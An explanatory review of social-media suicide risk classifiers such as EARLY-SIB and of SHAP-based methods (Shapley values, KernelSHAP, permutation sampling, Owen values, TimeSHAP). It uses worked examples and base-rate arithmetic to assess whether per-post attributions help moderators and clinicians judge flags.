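# SHAP explanations of per-user risk predictions from social media, and whether they help clinicians and moderators

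## Per-user risk scores and the people who review them

A user-level risk classifier is a machine-learning model that reads one person's history of posts and replies on a website and returns a single risk score. The score usually concerns suicidal ideation and behaviour (SIB), the clinical term for thoughts, plans or actions related to suicide. When the score passes a chosen threshold, the system sends a notice, called a flag, to a reviewer, usually a forum moderator or a clinician, who decides what to do. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) is a family of methods for splitting such a score into contributions, for example one per post. Its advocates hope that reviewers will handle flags better if they can see where the scores came from.

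More than 720,000 people die by suicide every year. Interest in using social media to predict suicide grew partly because older methods work badly. A meta-analysis of 365 studies, cited in *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (2026), found that long-term predictions of suicidal thoughts and behaviour were only slightly better than chance and had not improved in 50 years. Clinicians also see only the people who come to them. *Reading Between the Signs* (Blum, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which over two-thirds of people who died by suicide had had no contact with professional mental health care in the previous year. Proponents reason that many of these people may have written something online.

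### One post or one person

Much of the research is about classifying single posts. *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA* (2026) describes a typical task, a public competition in which systems sort Reddit posts into four levels: no explicit mention of suicide, suicidal thoughts without a plan, suicidal thoughts with self-harm or a plan, and a recent or past attempt. The systems must also quote the phrases that support the level and choose the relevant factors from a list of 24. The level and the evidence for it concern the same short post, so a reviewer who doubts the level can read the post.

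A score for a person is harder to check. The model in *Protective Factor-Aware Dynamic Influence Learning for Suicide Risk Prediction on Social Media* (2025) partly scores the person, using a sliding window of someone's recent posts to predict the risk level of what they write next. In *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals*, Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from ordinary Reddit activity whether a user would later post in r/SuicideWatch, a community about suicidal thoughts. Two psychologists on the team read the histories of 150 people who did. Before the first post there, they found no explicit suicidal content in 87% of the histories and only vague or indirect signs of distress in the rest. A reviewer who opens a history like this after a flag may well see no reason for the flag.

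A user's score may also depend on what other people wrote. In the same study, a model that used only a user's posts had an accuracy of 0.84. Adding posts by the people closest to that user in the comment network raised accuracy to 0.90, while adding the user's comments and other people's replies instead lowered it to 0.76.

### What a reviewer can do with a flag

*Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* argues that a risk score alone is not much use to anyone who has to act on it. What would help depends on who that person is.

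Robinson, Booth and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding the Needs of Moderators in Online Mental Health Forums* that moderators on the mostly British forums they studied support users directly, edit or delete distressing posts, and respond when someone seems at risk of harm. Some moderators are health professionals, some got the job because they have lived through similar problems, and others are volunteers with neither background. Blum and colleagues studied the forum of De Kindertelefoon, the Dutch helpline for young people. Volunteers supervised that forum and responded to what users wrote, according to the helpline's 2011 annual report (*Jaarverslag 2011*), but the practice may have changed since then.

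Moderators can take only modest steps. *Design Guidelines for Online Health Forums* (Marshall, Caton and colleagues, 2026) recommends matching the response to the level of concern. Low concern may call for an empathetic reply, medium concern for a private message or a pointer to a service, and high concern for a written risk protocol, which might include a crisis line or a call from a professional. Anonymity limits these steps, since some forums hold nothing about a user except an email address. Robinson and colleagues found that moderators on fully anonymous forums can feel powerless and unsure whether a user is safe.

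Clinicians know who the patient is and can ask them about their risk. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (2025) describes the usual process in three health systems, where a short depression questionnaire with one item about thoughts of death or self-harm can lead to a full suicide risk assessment and then to a referral for outpatient support or emergency care. A risk flag gives clinicians another reason to start this process. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of showing the flag in a randomised trial in neurology clinics, using scores from health records rather than social media. Clinicians who got a pop-up decided to screen the patient in 42% of encounters, against 4% for those who got only a quiet icon. Neither group had a recorded suicidal episode in the following 30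 days, so the trial could not show whether the extra screening helped anybody.

Showing clinicians their patients' social media has had similarly mixed results. Miller, Lhaksampa and colleagues (2025), in *Dashboard Intervention for Tracking Digital Social Media Activity in the Clinical Care*, randomised 97 patients who had agreed to share their messages and online activity. Clinicians with the dashboard talked with patients about their online lives more often, but depression scores did not differ from those under usual care. These patients had consented, unlike a teenager on an anonymous forum. *Testing a Dashboard Intervention for Tracking Digital Social Media Activity* (2025) mentions an earlier study in which therapists monitored the social media of adolescents at risk of suicide. Some of the adolescents said they might be less likely to seek support from peers online. If that reaction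 is common, a flagging system on a peer-support forum could discourage even users it never flags from seeking support there.

### How EARLY-SIB works

Blum and colleagues built EARLY-SIB to predict whether a young person who has not yet written a SIB post will write one. They collected over 37,000 posts, and all the replies to them, from De Kindertelefoon's forum, where people aged 12 to 18 talk anonymously about their problems. The organisation agreed to the collection, and a university ethics committee approved it.

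Two master's students studied the guidelines of the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard clinical instrument, and used them to label posts whose writers had added a suicide-related tag. On a trial batch of 100 posts, they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.66 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). After they discussed their disagreements, one of them labelled the rest. This produced 569 SIB posts and 138 posts that mentioned suicide but did not self-report SIB. The team then added 1,300 random posts without such tags or certain telltale phrases. One of the 200 that were checked contained SIB.

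The team used this set to fine-tune the language model LLaMA-3-8B as a detector. It caught 91% of the true cases (a recall of 0.91), and 92% of the cases it flagged were true (a precision of 0.92). The team then ran the detector on the whole forum. The 284 users with at least one detected SIB post formed the SIB class, and the other 7,256 formed the No-SIB class.

An item is one post or one reply. For a SIB user, EARLY-SIB gets only the items from before the first SIB post, so its input should exclude the disclosure itself. A user whose first item was a disclosure has no earlier items and falls outside the task. The paper describes the filter as a label on posts and does not specify whether it was also applied to replies, so a few disclosures in replies may remain in the input.

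The cut shortens the histories of SIB users and leaves everyone else's intact, so the length of a history might carry information about the label. Shimgekar and colleagues reduced this problem in their data by taking only the first ten posts of each comparison user, to match the average for SIB users. Blum and colleagues do not describe a similar step.

Histories are awkward input for a language model. Half of those on the forum exceed the length that models of the BERT type can take, and a quarter exceed even LLaMA's limit. EARLY-SIB therefore works in stages:

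1. A Dutch BERT model turns each item into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the text.
2. The vectors go in order into a bidirectional LSTM, a network that runs along the sequence in both directions, so that its output for each item also depends on the items before and after it.
3. An attention layer gives some items more weight than others, and the model averages the result into one vector for the whole history.
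4. Separately, a second BERT model takes a single string with the titles and tags of all the threads the user started or replied to, and turns that into another vector.
5. A final layer combines the two vectors into a prediction.

The model takes at most 30 items per user, adding posts first and then replies. This covers the full history of more than 90% of users, since the median user has three items and three-quarters have eight or fewer. When a user replies in a thread, the thread's title feeds into that user's score even though someone else wrote it. Blum and colleagues found that the title-and-tag branch performs well on its own.

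### The arithmetic of a flag

Ordinary accuracy is uninformative here because a model that never flagged anyone would label 96% of users correctly. Blum and colleagues instead use balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of each class that the model labels correctly. A model that never flags anyone scores 0.50. EARLY-SIB scored 0.73, with a recall of 0.71 and a precision of 0.10, averaged over five rounds of testing on users held out from training. An earlier design for detecting depression, which inspired EARLY-SIB's architecture, scored 0.67. LLaMA-3, with no training on the task, scored at most 0.57, partly because it often refused to answer.

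With a recall of 0.71, EARLY-SIB flags about 202 of the 284 SIB users. If 0.73 is the average of that recall and the share of No-SIB users it correctly leaves unflagged, that share is 0.75. It would then wrongly flag the other quarter of the 7,256 No-SIB users, or about 1,800 people.

| | SIB users | No-SIB users | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 202 | 1,814 | 2,016 |
| Not flagged | 82 | 5,442 | 5,524 |
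| All | 284 | 7,256 | 7,540 |

The counts are approximate because they come from rounded averages, but they match the published precision. About 202 of the 2,016 flags are correct, or 10%, so about nine in ten are false alarms.

The model still does better than chance. Of the 2,016 users it flagged, 202 belong to the SIB class, whereas a reviewer who picked 2,016 users at random would expect to find about 76. A flag raises the chance that a user belongs to the class from 3.8% to 10%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 1.5%. Precision is low because the base rate, the share of all users who belong to the SIB class, is only 3.8%. Users outside the class outnumber those in it by about 25 to 1, so even a moderate error rate among them produces many more false flags than true ones.

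This is why precision figures from balanced test sets mislead. Shimgekar and colleagues report a precision and a recall of 0.90 on 500 users who later posted in r/SuicideWatch and 500 who did not, which implies a false alarm for about one in ten of the comparison users. At the same error rates on De Kindertelefoon, the model would find 256 of the 284 but also flag about 726 other users, for a precision of 26%. The true figure would probably be lower, because the comparison users had never taken part in a mental health community and should be easier to tell apart from at-risk users than teenagers on a help forum are.

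Blum and colleagues accept the low precision because they consider missing someone at risk far worse than checking a false alarm. That holds if checking takes little effort and does no harm, but they concede elsewhere in the paper that people flagged by mistake may face stigma, anxiety and a loss of privacy, and that a forum may lack the staff to respond to everyone.

Clinical researchers are having much the same argument about prediction models in general. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises against using them to predict repeat self-harm, partly because they predict poorly. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (2025) points out that the evidence review behind this advice included only two studies. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, object to the preoccupation with precision. They prefer an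 estimated probability to a high-risk label and argue that the right threshold depends on the clinical context.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel seem right about the threshold. Walsh and colleagues prompted clinicians whenever the predicted risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days was 2% or more, which is defensible when the only consequence is a few questions from a doctor. A one-in-ten chance is likewise enough to justify a friendly message from a moderator, but it is a poor basis for breaking a teenager's anonymity. Even so, the 1,800 false alarms remain, and a reviewer who wants to do more than send a friendly message has to work out which flags to trust.

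### What the label leaves out

The table counts someone as a SIB user if another classifier detected a SIB post by them. This label reflects only what people wrote on one forum, and Blum and colleagues state that it is not a clinical outcome. A person can be at risk and never post about it. Shimgekar and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which estimates that only 46.3% of people with suicidal thoughts disclose them. Some of the 1,800 users counted as "false alarms" may therefore have had suicidal thoughts, but these data don't show how many.

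The label also errs in the other direction, because the annotation rules count past episodes as SIB. A user who writes that life is better now, but that they nearly gave up two years ago, is therefore labelled SIB. The detector also makes mistakes. Its precision of 0.92 was measured on a labelled set in which 28% of posts were SIB, and SIB posts are surely much rarer on the forum as a whole. The base-rate problem could therefore affect the labels too, though perhaps only mildly, because the posts that the detector is most likely to mistake for SIB are also rare.

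In *Psychological and Behavioral Insights From Social Media Users*, Yang and Li (2025) studied 1,047 Facebook users who had filled in a 20-question depression scale, and counted those who scored above 25 as depressed. Labels based on a questionnaire don't depend on what people choose to post, but they do require people to fill it in, which rules them out for an anonymous forum where the aim is to notice people who have not asked for help.

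### What an explanation is supposed to do

A SHAP explanation starts with a base score, the model's output when a neutral stand-in has replaced every item. It then divides the difference between the base score and the user's actual score among the items. Each item's share, called its attribution, is its average effect on the score over all the orders in which the items could be added. For a hypothetical user with a base score of 0.30 and an actual score of 0.62, a post about dreading school might get +0.20, a reply to someone who sleeps badly +0.15, and a reply recommending a TV series −0.03. These sum to 0.32, the difference between the two scores.

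Blum and colleagues trained EARLY-SIB on equal numbers of SIB and No-SIB users, so the score that SHAP divides up is scaled to a forum where half of all users belong to the SIB class. It is not the chance that a user on the real forum will disclose SIB. Even if the score were perfectly calibrated for the balanced forum, an output of 0.50 would mean about a 4% chance on the real one, and an output of 0.90 about 26%. A reviewer who takes a SHAP bar of +0.20 to mean "20 percentage points more likely" will be far off.

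People who propose such explanations tend to have several aims, and an explanation can serve one and fail another. The most modest aim is to help a reviewer find the relevant posts faster. For this purpose, Blum and colleagues suggest sending moderators an alert together with the most predictive items. This could save time when a user has 30 long posts, but it would save little for the median user, who has three items. A shortlist can also mislead when the score depends on many items at once, as it usually does with EARLY-SIB.

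Spotting false alarms is a more ambitious use, but most of the benefit would have to come from it, because nine in ten flags are wrong. A moderator might see that a high score rests mainly on the title of someone else's thread, or on a kind reply to a stranger, and set the flag aside. But SHAP explains the model's output whether or not that output is right, and the attributions for a wrong flag add up just as they do for a correct one. SHAP can help here only if the attributions behind false alarms differ from those behind true cases in a way a moderator can recognise, and its mathematics doesn't guarantee that they do.

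Clinicians and moderators may also use an explanation to justify an action to a colleague, a parent, or the young person who asks why a moderator has written to them. "The model gave weight to these two posts" is a true answer if the attributions are accurate, and it gives the person something specific to dispute. It is not a clinical reason for concern, but it can easily be mistaken for one. A moderator who reads a sad post next to a large red bar may become more confident in the flag than they should be when it has only a one-in-ten chance of being right.

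## Computing how much each post contributes to a score

SHAP computes attributions by running the model many times on incomplete copies of a user's history. Each copy keeps some of the items, called a coalition, and replaces the rest with a background input, such as an empty or average post. Dividing the difference between the user's score and the base score among the items is hard because an item's effect can depend on which other items are present.

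The method for working out how much each post contributes to a risk score comes from game theory. In *A value for n-person games*, Lloyd Shapley (1953) proposed a way to calculate what taking part in a game is worth to a player when different coalitions can earn different amounts. The result is now called the Shapley value. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For a risk score, the posts are the players and the model's output is what they earn.

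### The formula and an example

The Shapley value of item *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of the user's $n$ items. $S$ is a coalition that does not include *i*, $|S|$ is the number of items in it, and $v(S)$ is the model's output given only those items. The term in square brackets is the change in the score when *i* is added to $S$. The exclamation marks are factorials, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The sum runs over every $S$, including the empty one. The fraction is the share of all $n!$ orderings of the items in which exactly the items in $S$ come before *i*, so $\phi_i$ is the average effect of adding *i* over all orderings.

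Suppose a user has written three items. A is a post about falling out with a close friend, B is a reply that mentions sleeping badly, and C is a reply recommending a book. The model gives these scores:

| Items kept | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The items can be added in six orders. In the order B, A, C, for example, B raises the score from 0.20 to 0.30, A raises it to 0.70, and C lowers it to 0.62.

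| Order | Effect of A | Effect of B | Effect of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.15 | 0.35 | −0.08 |
| A, C, B | 0.15 | 0.32 | −0.05 |
| B, A, C | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.08 |
| B, C, A | 0.37 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| C, A, B | 0.15 | 0.32 | −0.05 |
| C, B, A | 0.37 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| Average | 0.265 | 0.215 | −0.060 |

The averages are the Shapley values. They sum to 0.42, the actual score of 0.62 minus the base score of 0.20. The formula gives the same answer with less writing. It weights A's contribution to the empty coalition by 1/3, to B alone and C alone by 1/6 each, and to B and C together by 1/3, so A's value is 0.15/3 + 0.40/6 + 0.15/6 + 0.37/3 = 0.265.

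A simpler method is to remove one item at a time from the full history and measure how far the score drops. This gives 0.37 for A, 0.32 for B and −0.08 for C. These sum to 0.61, which is more than the 0.42 to be divided among the items.

Most of the excess comes from a joint effect, a part of the score that appears only when two or more items are present together. A alone adds 0.15 and B alone adds 0.10, but together they add 0.50, so their joint effect is 0.25. Removing either one eliminates this effect, so one-at-a-time removal counts it twice. The Shapley value splits it equally between A and B. All three items also have a joint effect of −0.03, which removal counts three times and the Shapley value splits into thirds. A's Shapley value is therefore 0.15 + 0.125 − 0.01 = 0.265.

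### Why use this split?

Shapley proved that three axioms determine the value uniquely. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* lists them as efficiency, symmetry and linearity. Efficiency means that the attributions add up to the total, and the encyclopedia's version also implies that a post which never changes the score gets zero. Symmetry means that two posts with the same effect in every coalition get the same attribution. Linearity means that if a score is the sum of two other scores, each attribution is the sum of the two corresponding attributions. A forum that averages the outputs of several models can therefore average their attributions too.

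Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and restated the case for Shapley values in terms of models. They considered every explanation that consists of a base score plus one number for each input present. Only Shapley values, they proved, have the following properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the base score and the attributions sum to the model's actual output.
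- **Missingness:** an input that is absent from the original gets an attribution of zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that an input raises the score at least as much as before, whatever else is present, its attribution does not fall.

Without consistency, a post's attribution could shrink after developers retrain a classifier, even if the new model relies more on that post.

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether the split agrees with people's intuitions. They told participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk a story about three men who were paid according to the best score among them. The men got 5, 4 and 0 questions right, so they earned $5. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. Crediting each man with the amount the group would lose without him would instead give the top scorer $1 and the others nothing. Across two such stories, people's answers agreed with Lundberg and Lee's method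 much better than with LIME and DeepLIFT, two earlier explanation methods.

Posts can overlap in the same way. If a teenager describes the same worry in two posts, removing either one may barely change the score, so removing posts one at a time would make the worry seem unimportant. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in forecasting models, where one-at-a-time scores understated the importance of inputs that could substitute for each other.

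The uniqueness theorem assumes a fixed way of removing items and covers only explanations that give one number per item. No such explanation can show that 0.25 of the score in the example depends on A and B occurring together. A moderator who sees +0.265 next to A could easily think that A adds that much by itself, when A alone adds only 0.15.

### Thirty items are too many to do exactly

A history of *n* items has 2 to the power *n* coalitions. Running the model once on every coalition for EARLY-SIB's maximum of 30 items would take 1,073,741,824 runs. At 1,000 runs a second, explaining one user's score would take more than 12 days.

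Most users on De Kindertelefoon have much shorter histories, though. The median user has three items, which need eight runs, and eight items need 256. Blum and colleagues report that a user with 15 items is at the 86th percentile, and 15 items need only 32,768 runs. An exact calculation therefore looks practical for most users, and estimating their values instead would add noise for little benefit. At least a quarter of users have a single item, which gets the whole difference between the score and the base score, so SHAP can't help a moderator rank items for these users.

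The main text of the EARLY-SIB paper does not name the estimator the team used. The choice of estimator makes little difference for short histories, where a good one can cover every coalition, but it could affect the ranking of posts in long histories.

### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP turns the problem into a regression. It draws a sample of coalitions, runs the model on each one, and fits a straight-line formula that predicts the score from which items are present. The fitted coefficients are the attributions. For this to give Shapley values, each coalition needs a particular weight:

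$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The symbol $\binom{n}{|S|}$ is the number of coalitions of size $|S|$. The empty and full coalitions would have infinite weight, so the method forces the formula to match the model exactly for those two. The attributions therefore sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the full and empty coalitions.

In the three-item example, the six remaining coalitions each have a weight of 1/3. The regression fits each item's value as closely as possible to its effect when added first and its effect when added last. For A, these effects are 0.15 and 0.37, with a midpoint of 0.26. The midpoints for B and C are 0.21 and −0.065. The three midpoints sum to 0.405, which is 0.015 short of 0.42, so the best fit adds 0.005 to each. This gives 0.265, 0.215 and −0.060, the exact Shapley values.

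With 30 items, a coalition of one item has about 40 million times the weight of a coalition of 15. The 60 coalitions that contain either one item or all but one carry about a quarter of the total weight, so it makes sense to evaluate those first and use the remaining evaluations to sample the sizes in between.

Lundberg and Lee tested KernelSHAP on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its inputs and one that used only 3 of 100. KernelSHAP needed fewer model runs than an older sampling method to reach similar accuracy, especially when they added regularisation, which in their test favoured explanations with few non-zero attributions. This kind of regularisation helps when only a few inputs matter. It is a doubtful choice for EARLY-SIB, whose scores usually depend on many items, because it could set many small but real contributions to zero.

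### Permutation sampling

The most direct alternative to going through every order is to sample some at random. For each sampled order, the method starts from the empty history, adds the items one by one, and records how much each changes the score. With 30 items, this takes 31 runs of the model and gives one estimate per item. The method then averages each item's estimates across the sampled orders.

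The changes along any single order add up to the score minus the base score, because each step starts where the previous one ended. Zhao and colleagues point out that the estimates therefore have the correct sum however few orders one samples. A correct sum is thus no evidence that the individual attributions are accurate. In the example above, the single order A, B, C gives 0.15, 0.35 and −0.08, which correctly sum to 0.42 but wrongly rank B above A.

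An easy improvement is to follow each random order with its reverse. Averaging A, B, C with C, B, A gives 0.26, 0.225 and −0.065, which is close to the exact answer. For any two items, each comes before the other once in the pair of orders, so their joint effect is split equally between them. Only joint effects among three or more items, here the −0.03, can still cause an error. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that paired sampling is exact when no joint effect involves more than two inputs. In other cases, the typical error falls with the square root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes four times as many pairs. A hundred pairs for a 30-item history would need roughly 6,000 runs.

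Whether permutation sampling or KernelSHAP is more accurate depends partly on whether they are compared at the same number of samples or the same number of model runs. Mayer and Wüthrich found smaller errors for permutation sampling when both methods drew the same number of samples. But each order drawn in permutation sampling needs many model runs, while each coalition drawn in KernelSHAP needs only one, so KernelSHAP may be more accurate for the same number of runs. *PolySHAP* (2026) cites a recent benchmark in which both were among the most accurate estimators. It also extends KernelSHAP with terms for the joint effects of inputs, which improved accuracy. It proves that using KernelSHAP with paired samples is equivalent to including the terms for pairs of inputs.

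For posting histories, permutation sampling is easy to explain and check. A developer can run it twice with different random orders and see whether the same posts rank highest. If they don't, the ranking is too unstable to send to a moderator.

### Treating related items as a group

Items on a forum often belong together, such as five replies in one thread. The Owen value is a variant of the Shapley value that accounts for such groups by averaging only over orders in which each group's members stay next to each other. In effect, it divides the score among the groups, then divides each group's share among its members. These are often called partition explanations in SHAP software, and the groups can be nested, such as words within sentences within posts.

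If A and B in the example come from one thread, four of the six orders remain: A, B, C; B, A, C; C, A, B; and C, B, A. The averages become 0.2675, 0.2175 and −0.065, which still sum to 0.42. The change is small because C interacts little with the other two. When every item is its own group, or all items are in one group, the Owen value equals the Shapley value.

Grouping items can greatly reduce the number of model runs. Exact Owen values for thirty items in six groups of five need 5,824 runs, because at most one group is partly present in any run. *GRAIL* (2026), a method for explaining time series, uses Owen values partly for this reason.

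Giving each group a single attribution, without splitting it further, takes even less computation. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of cutting a time series into such segments. The number of segments affected the quality of the explanations more than the method of cutting did. The same may not hold for threads, but the result suggests that a forum should test coarse and fine groupings before worrying about exact boundaries.

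Grouping posts makes sense when a reviewer would read them together anyway. It works less well for users with long, scattered histories, because a poor choice of groups changes the attributions even when the model stays the same. For those users, ungrouped permutation sampling seems safer.

### Probability or log-odds

SHAP can divide any number the model outputs among the posts. Many classifiers first compute log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and then convert them to a probability *p* between 0 and 1. This conversion makes each post's effect on the probability depend on the other posts, even if their effects on the log-odds simply add up. A post that adds 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but a probability of 0.90 only to 0.96. On the probability scale, the same post therefore gets a smaller attribution when the rest of the history already indicates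 high risk.

*OrdShap* (Hill et al., 2025) compared the two cases using artificial sequences. One model added up a value for each token, and the other passed the same sum through the squashing function. The additive model gave constant attributions across all the sequences. This makes log-odds a better scale for checking whether similar posts have similar effects for different users.

Log-odds also help with the problem that EARLY-SIB trained on equal numbers of SIB and No-SIB users. If its outputs are well calibrated for that balanced group, correcting them for the forum's real base rate means subtracting about 3.2 from every log-odds value. The base score shifts by the same amount as the actual score, so the attributions stay the same. On the probability scale they shrink drastically:

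| Scale | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, balanced forum | 0.265 | 0.215 | −0.060 | 0.420 |
| Log-odds, either forum | 1.22 | 0.98 | −0.32 | 1.88 |
| Probability, real forum | 0.032 | 0.028 | −0.010 | 0.050 |

On the real forum, this user's chance of belonging to the SIB class would rise from about 1% at the base score to 6%, and A would account for 3.2 percentage points of the increase. A moderator would most likely want the figures in the last row, but log-odds are better for a developer who wants to compare users or model versions. Blum and colleagues do not specify in their main text which scale they used.

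### TimeSHAP and recurrent models

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) adapts KernelSHAP to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one event at a time. After each event, the network updates its hidden state, a list of numbers that carries information forward from earlier events. The team worked mainly at Feedzai, which builds fraud-detection systems, and wanted to explain why a model predicted that someone had taken over a customer's bank account.

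Ordinary KernelSHAP changes only the model's current input. With a recurrent model, that is the latest event, while the hidden state stays fixed. The explanation then attributes all of the score to the latest event, even if the score is high because of something the customer did last week. Treating the hidden state as an additional input would give the entire past a single attribution. Bento and colleagues instead perturb the whole original sequence.

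TimeSHAP arranges the input as a grid, with one column per event and one row per feature, such as the amount of a transaction. To switch off an event, it replaces the event's whole column with the average feature values from the training data. The model processes the altered sequence from the beginning, so the change also affects every later hidden state. KernelSHAP estimates each event's attribution from many such runs, with different combinations of events switched off. Replacing rows instead of columns gives an attribution for each feature across the whole history.

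EARLY-SIB also has a recurrent part, and switching off whole items before they reach it would work in the same way. Splitting the score among the outputs of its LSTM would not work, because each output already contains information from neighbouring items. The rows are less useful on a forum, because a moderator could not interpret the individual numbers that BERT produces for a post, whereas the rows in the bank's data have meanings such as age or location.

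#### Pruning the past

Bank histories are long, with a median of about 139 events in a sample of 1,000 sequences that the model had classed as fraud. TimeSHAP therefore merges older events into one group before it estimates the rest. It first splits the sequence into the latest event and everything before it, and computes exact Shapley values for the two parts, which takes only four coalitions. It then moves the boundary back one event at a time until the older part's attribution falls below a chosen tolerance, and treats that part as a single player.

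Suppose the items in the example came in the order C, A, B. With the boundary before B, the older part (C and A) has an attribution of 0.21. With the boundary before A, the older part is just C, with an attribution of −0.065. At the tolerance of 0.025 that Bento and colleagues chose, no items would be merged, because even C's attribution exceeds the tolerance in absolute value.

They allowed up to 32,000 sampled coalitions, enough to explain a sequence of about 15 events exactly. Pruning brought many more sequences under that limit:

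| | No pruning | Tolerance 0.01 | Tolerance 0.025 | Tolerance 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median events to explain | 138.5 | 23 | 14 | 9 |
| Sequences short enough for exact values | 10.0% | 36.5% | 58.3% | 78.8% |
| Relative standard deviation over 10 runs | 1.71 | 1.09 | 0.98 | 0.68 |

The last row shows how much the attributions varied when Bento and colleagues repeated the calculation. Pruning reduced this variation a lot, but at the tolerance they chose, the standard deviation was still about as large as the mean. The measure exaggerates the variation for attributions near zero because it divides by the mean. Even so, a fraud analyst who ran the explanation twice might have seen noticeably different numbers for the longer sequences.

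Pruning can also hide important older posts, because the tolerance applies to the older events' combined attribution. If an old worrying post contributes +0.10 and an old cheerful one −0.09, the two may nearly cancel, and pruning may then merge both into the group of older events. A forum with at most 30 items per user can avoid this risk by not pruning.

#### What the fraud model relied on

The model caught 79.9% of frauds in the test data while wrongly flagging 0.89% of legitimate cases. On average, TimeSHAP attributed 41% of the score to the latest event and 59% to earlier ones. The four events before the latest had noticeable average contributions. The average for older events was near zero, although some sequences had important events up to 20 steps back.

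Individual cases can differ widely from the average. In one sequence of 286 events with a score of 0.84, the latest transaction contributed 0.001, while the event four steps earlier contributed 0.48. That earlier event was an enrolment, a category that includes password changes and logins from new devices, and it was followed by a login and a transaction. Fraud analysts recognised this as a typical takeover pattern. An explanation of the latest event alone would have missed the enrolment.

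The customer's age also had a high average attribution of 0.090, close to that of the type of event. Fraudsters often target older people, so relying on age could have been reasonable. The high attribution still gave Bento and colleagues a reason to audit the model for bias, and they later found that its false positive rate differed for older clients. SHAP alone could not have shown this, because an attribution for age measures how much the model relies on age, not whether the resulting errors fall more heavily on one group.

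There is no reason to expect the 41% figure to carry over to a forum, because a new post is not equivalent to a suspicious payment. Blum and colleagues tested how much history their model needs. Balanced accuracy was 0.65 with only the latest item, rose with more items, and levelled off at around 0.72 beyond roughly 15. Older items clearly help, but these results measure performance across all users, so they are little help in identifying which item matters for any one user.

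### Newer methods for sequences

*C-SHAP for time series* (2025) notes that TimeSHAP's pruning assumes recurrent models rely mainly on the later part of a sequence. This is plausible for the fraud model, which only reads forwards. But EARLY-SIB's recurrent layer reads in both directions and its attention layer can emphasise any item, so early posts may influence the score as much as later ones.

*GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) argues that methods such as TimeSHAP usually define the players along one axis, either events or features, and so miss patterns that involve several variables over a stretch of time. It instead uses groups of variables within time segments as players. This could suit a model that combines inputs such as posting frequency and time of day, but it is less useful for a model that takes only text.

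Zhao and colleagues' TempShap uses paired permutation sampling to compute an attribution for each feature at each time. Its main version explains the model's error, so a positive attribution means that an input made the forecast more accurate. Computing the error requires knowing the outcome, so developers could use the idea to study past false alarms, but a moderator cannot use it on a new flag.

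*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (Escudero-Arnanz, Soguero-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) extends TimeSHAP to a model that updates its prediction at every time step of an intensive-care stay. A similar method could show a moderator how the attributions changed after each new post. *Unifying Prediction and Explanation in Time-Series Transformers via Shapley-based Pretraining* (Cheng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to produce a prediction and Shapley-based attributions in a single run. On eight public datasets, the attributions were similar to those from the usual calculation. This would help a platform that explains millions of scores, but it requires training a new model, which is hard to justify for a forum where most histories are short enough to explain exactly.

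Ordinary SHAP removes items but leaves the rest in their original order, so an attribution mixes the effect of a post's content with the effect of its position in the history. In OrdShap, Hill and colleagues also shuffle the sequence and report separate values for content and position. A positive position value means the model's output increases when the item comes later.

In one of Hill and colleagues' hospital examples, KernelSHAP gave a high attribution to a bedside glucose test. OrdShap attributed most of this to the test's position near the end of the record. Position mattered much less for film reviews, where reordering the sentences hardly changed the predicted sentiment. OrdShap's content values did only slightly better than KernelSHAP on most of the tests they ran with shuffled inputs, and slightly worse on one of the film-review tests.

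For a forum, the method could show whether a post about bad sleep has a high attribution because of its content or because it is the user's most recent post. Order may not matter much in EARLY-SIB, since removing the LSTM lowered balanced accuracy only from 0.73 to 0.71. Shuffling also creates histories that no real user would write, such as a thank-you for advice before the request for it, and the model's scores for those histories may not be meaningful.

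## Choosing the units to explain and what replaces a removed post

An attribution compares the model's output with and without part of its input. A developer must first choose what counts as a part and what replaces it when it is removed. For short histories, these two choices matter far more than the choice of estimator.

### Words, items and measured features

The obvious unit for a moderator is the individual post, because a moderator can open it, see when the user wrote it, read the replies and answer it. But a post's attribution doesn't show which part of the post affected the prediction, which is a drawback when the post is several paragraphs long.

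Words are more precise units but harder to interpret. If "home" gets a high attribution in "I don't want to go home yet", the reviewer still has to read the sentence to find out why. A long history can also contain thousands of words, so a list of the top ten leaves out nearly all of them.

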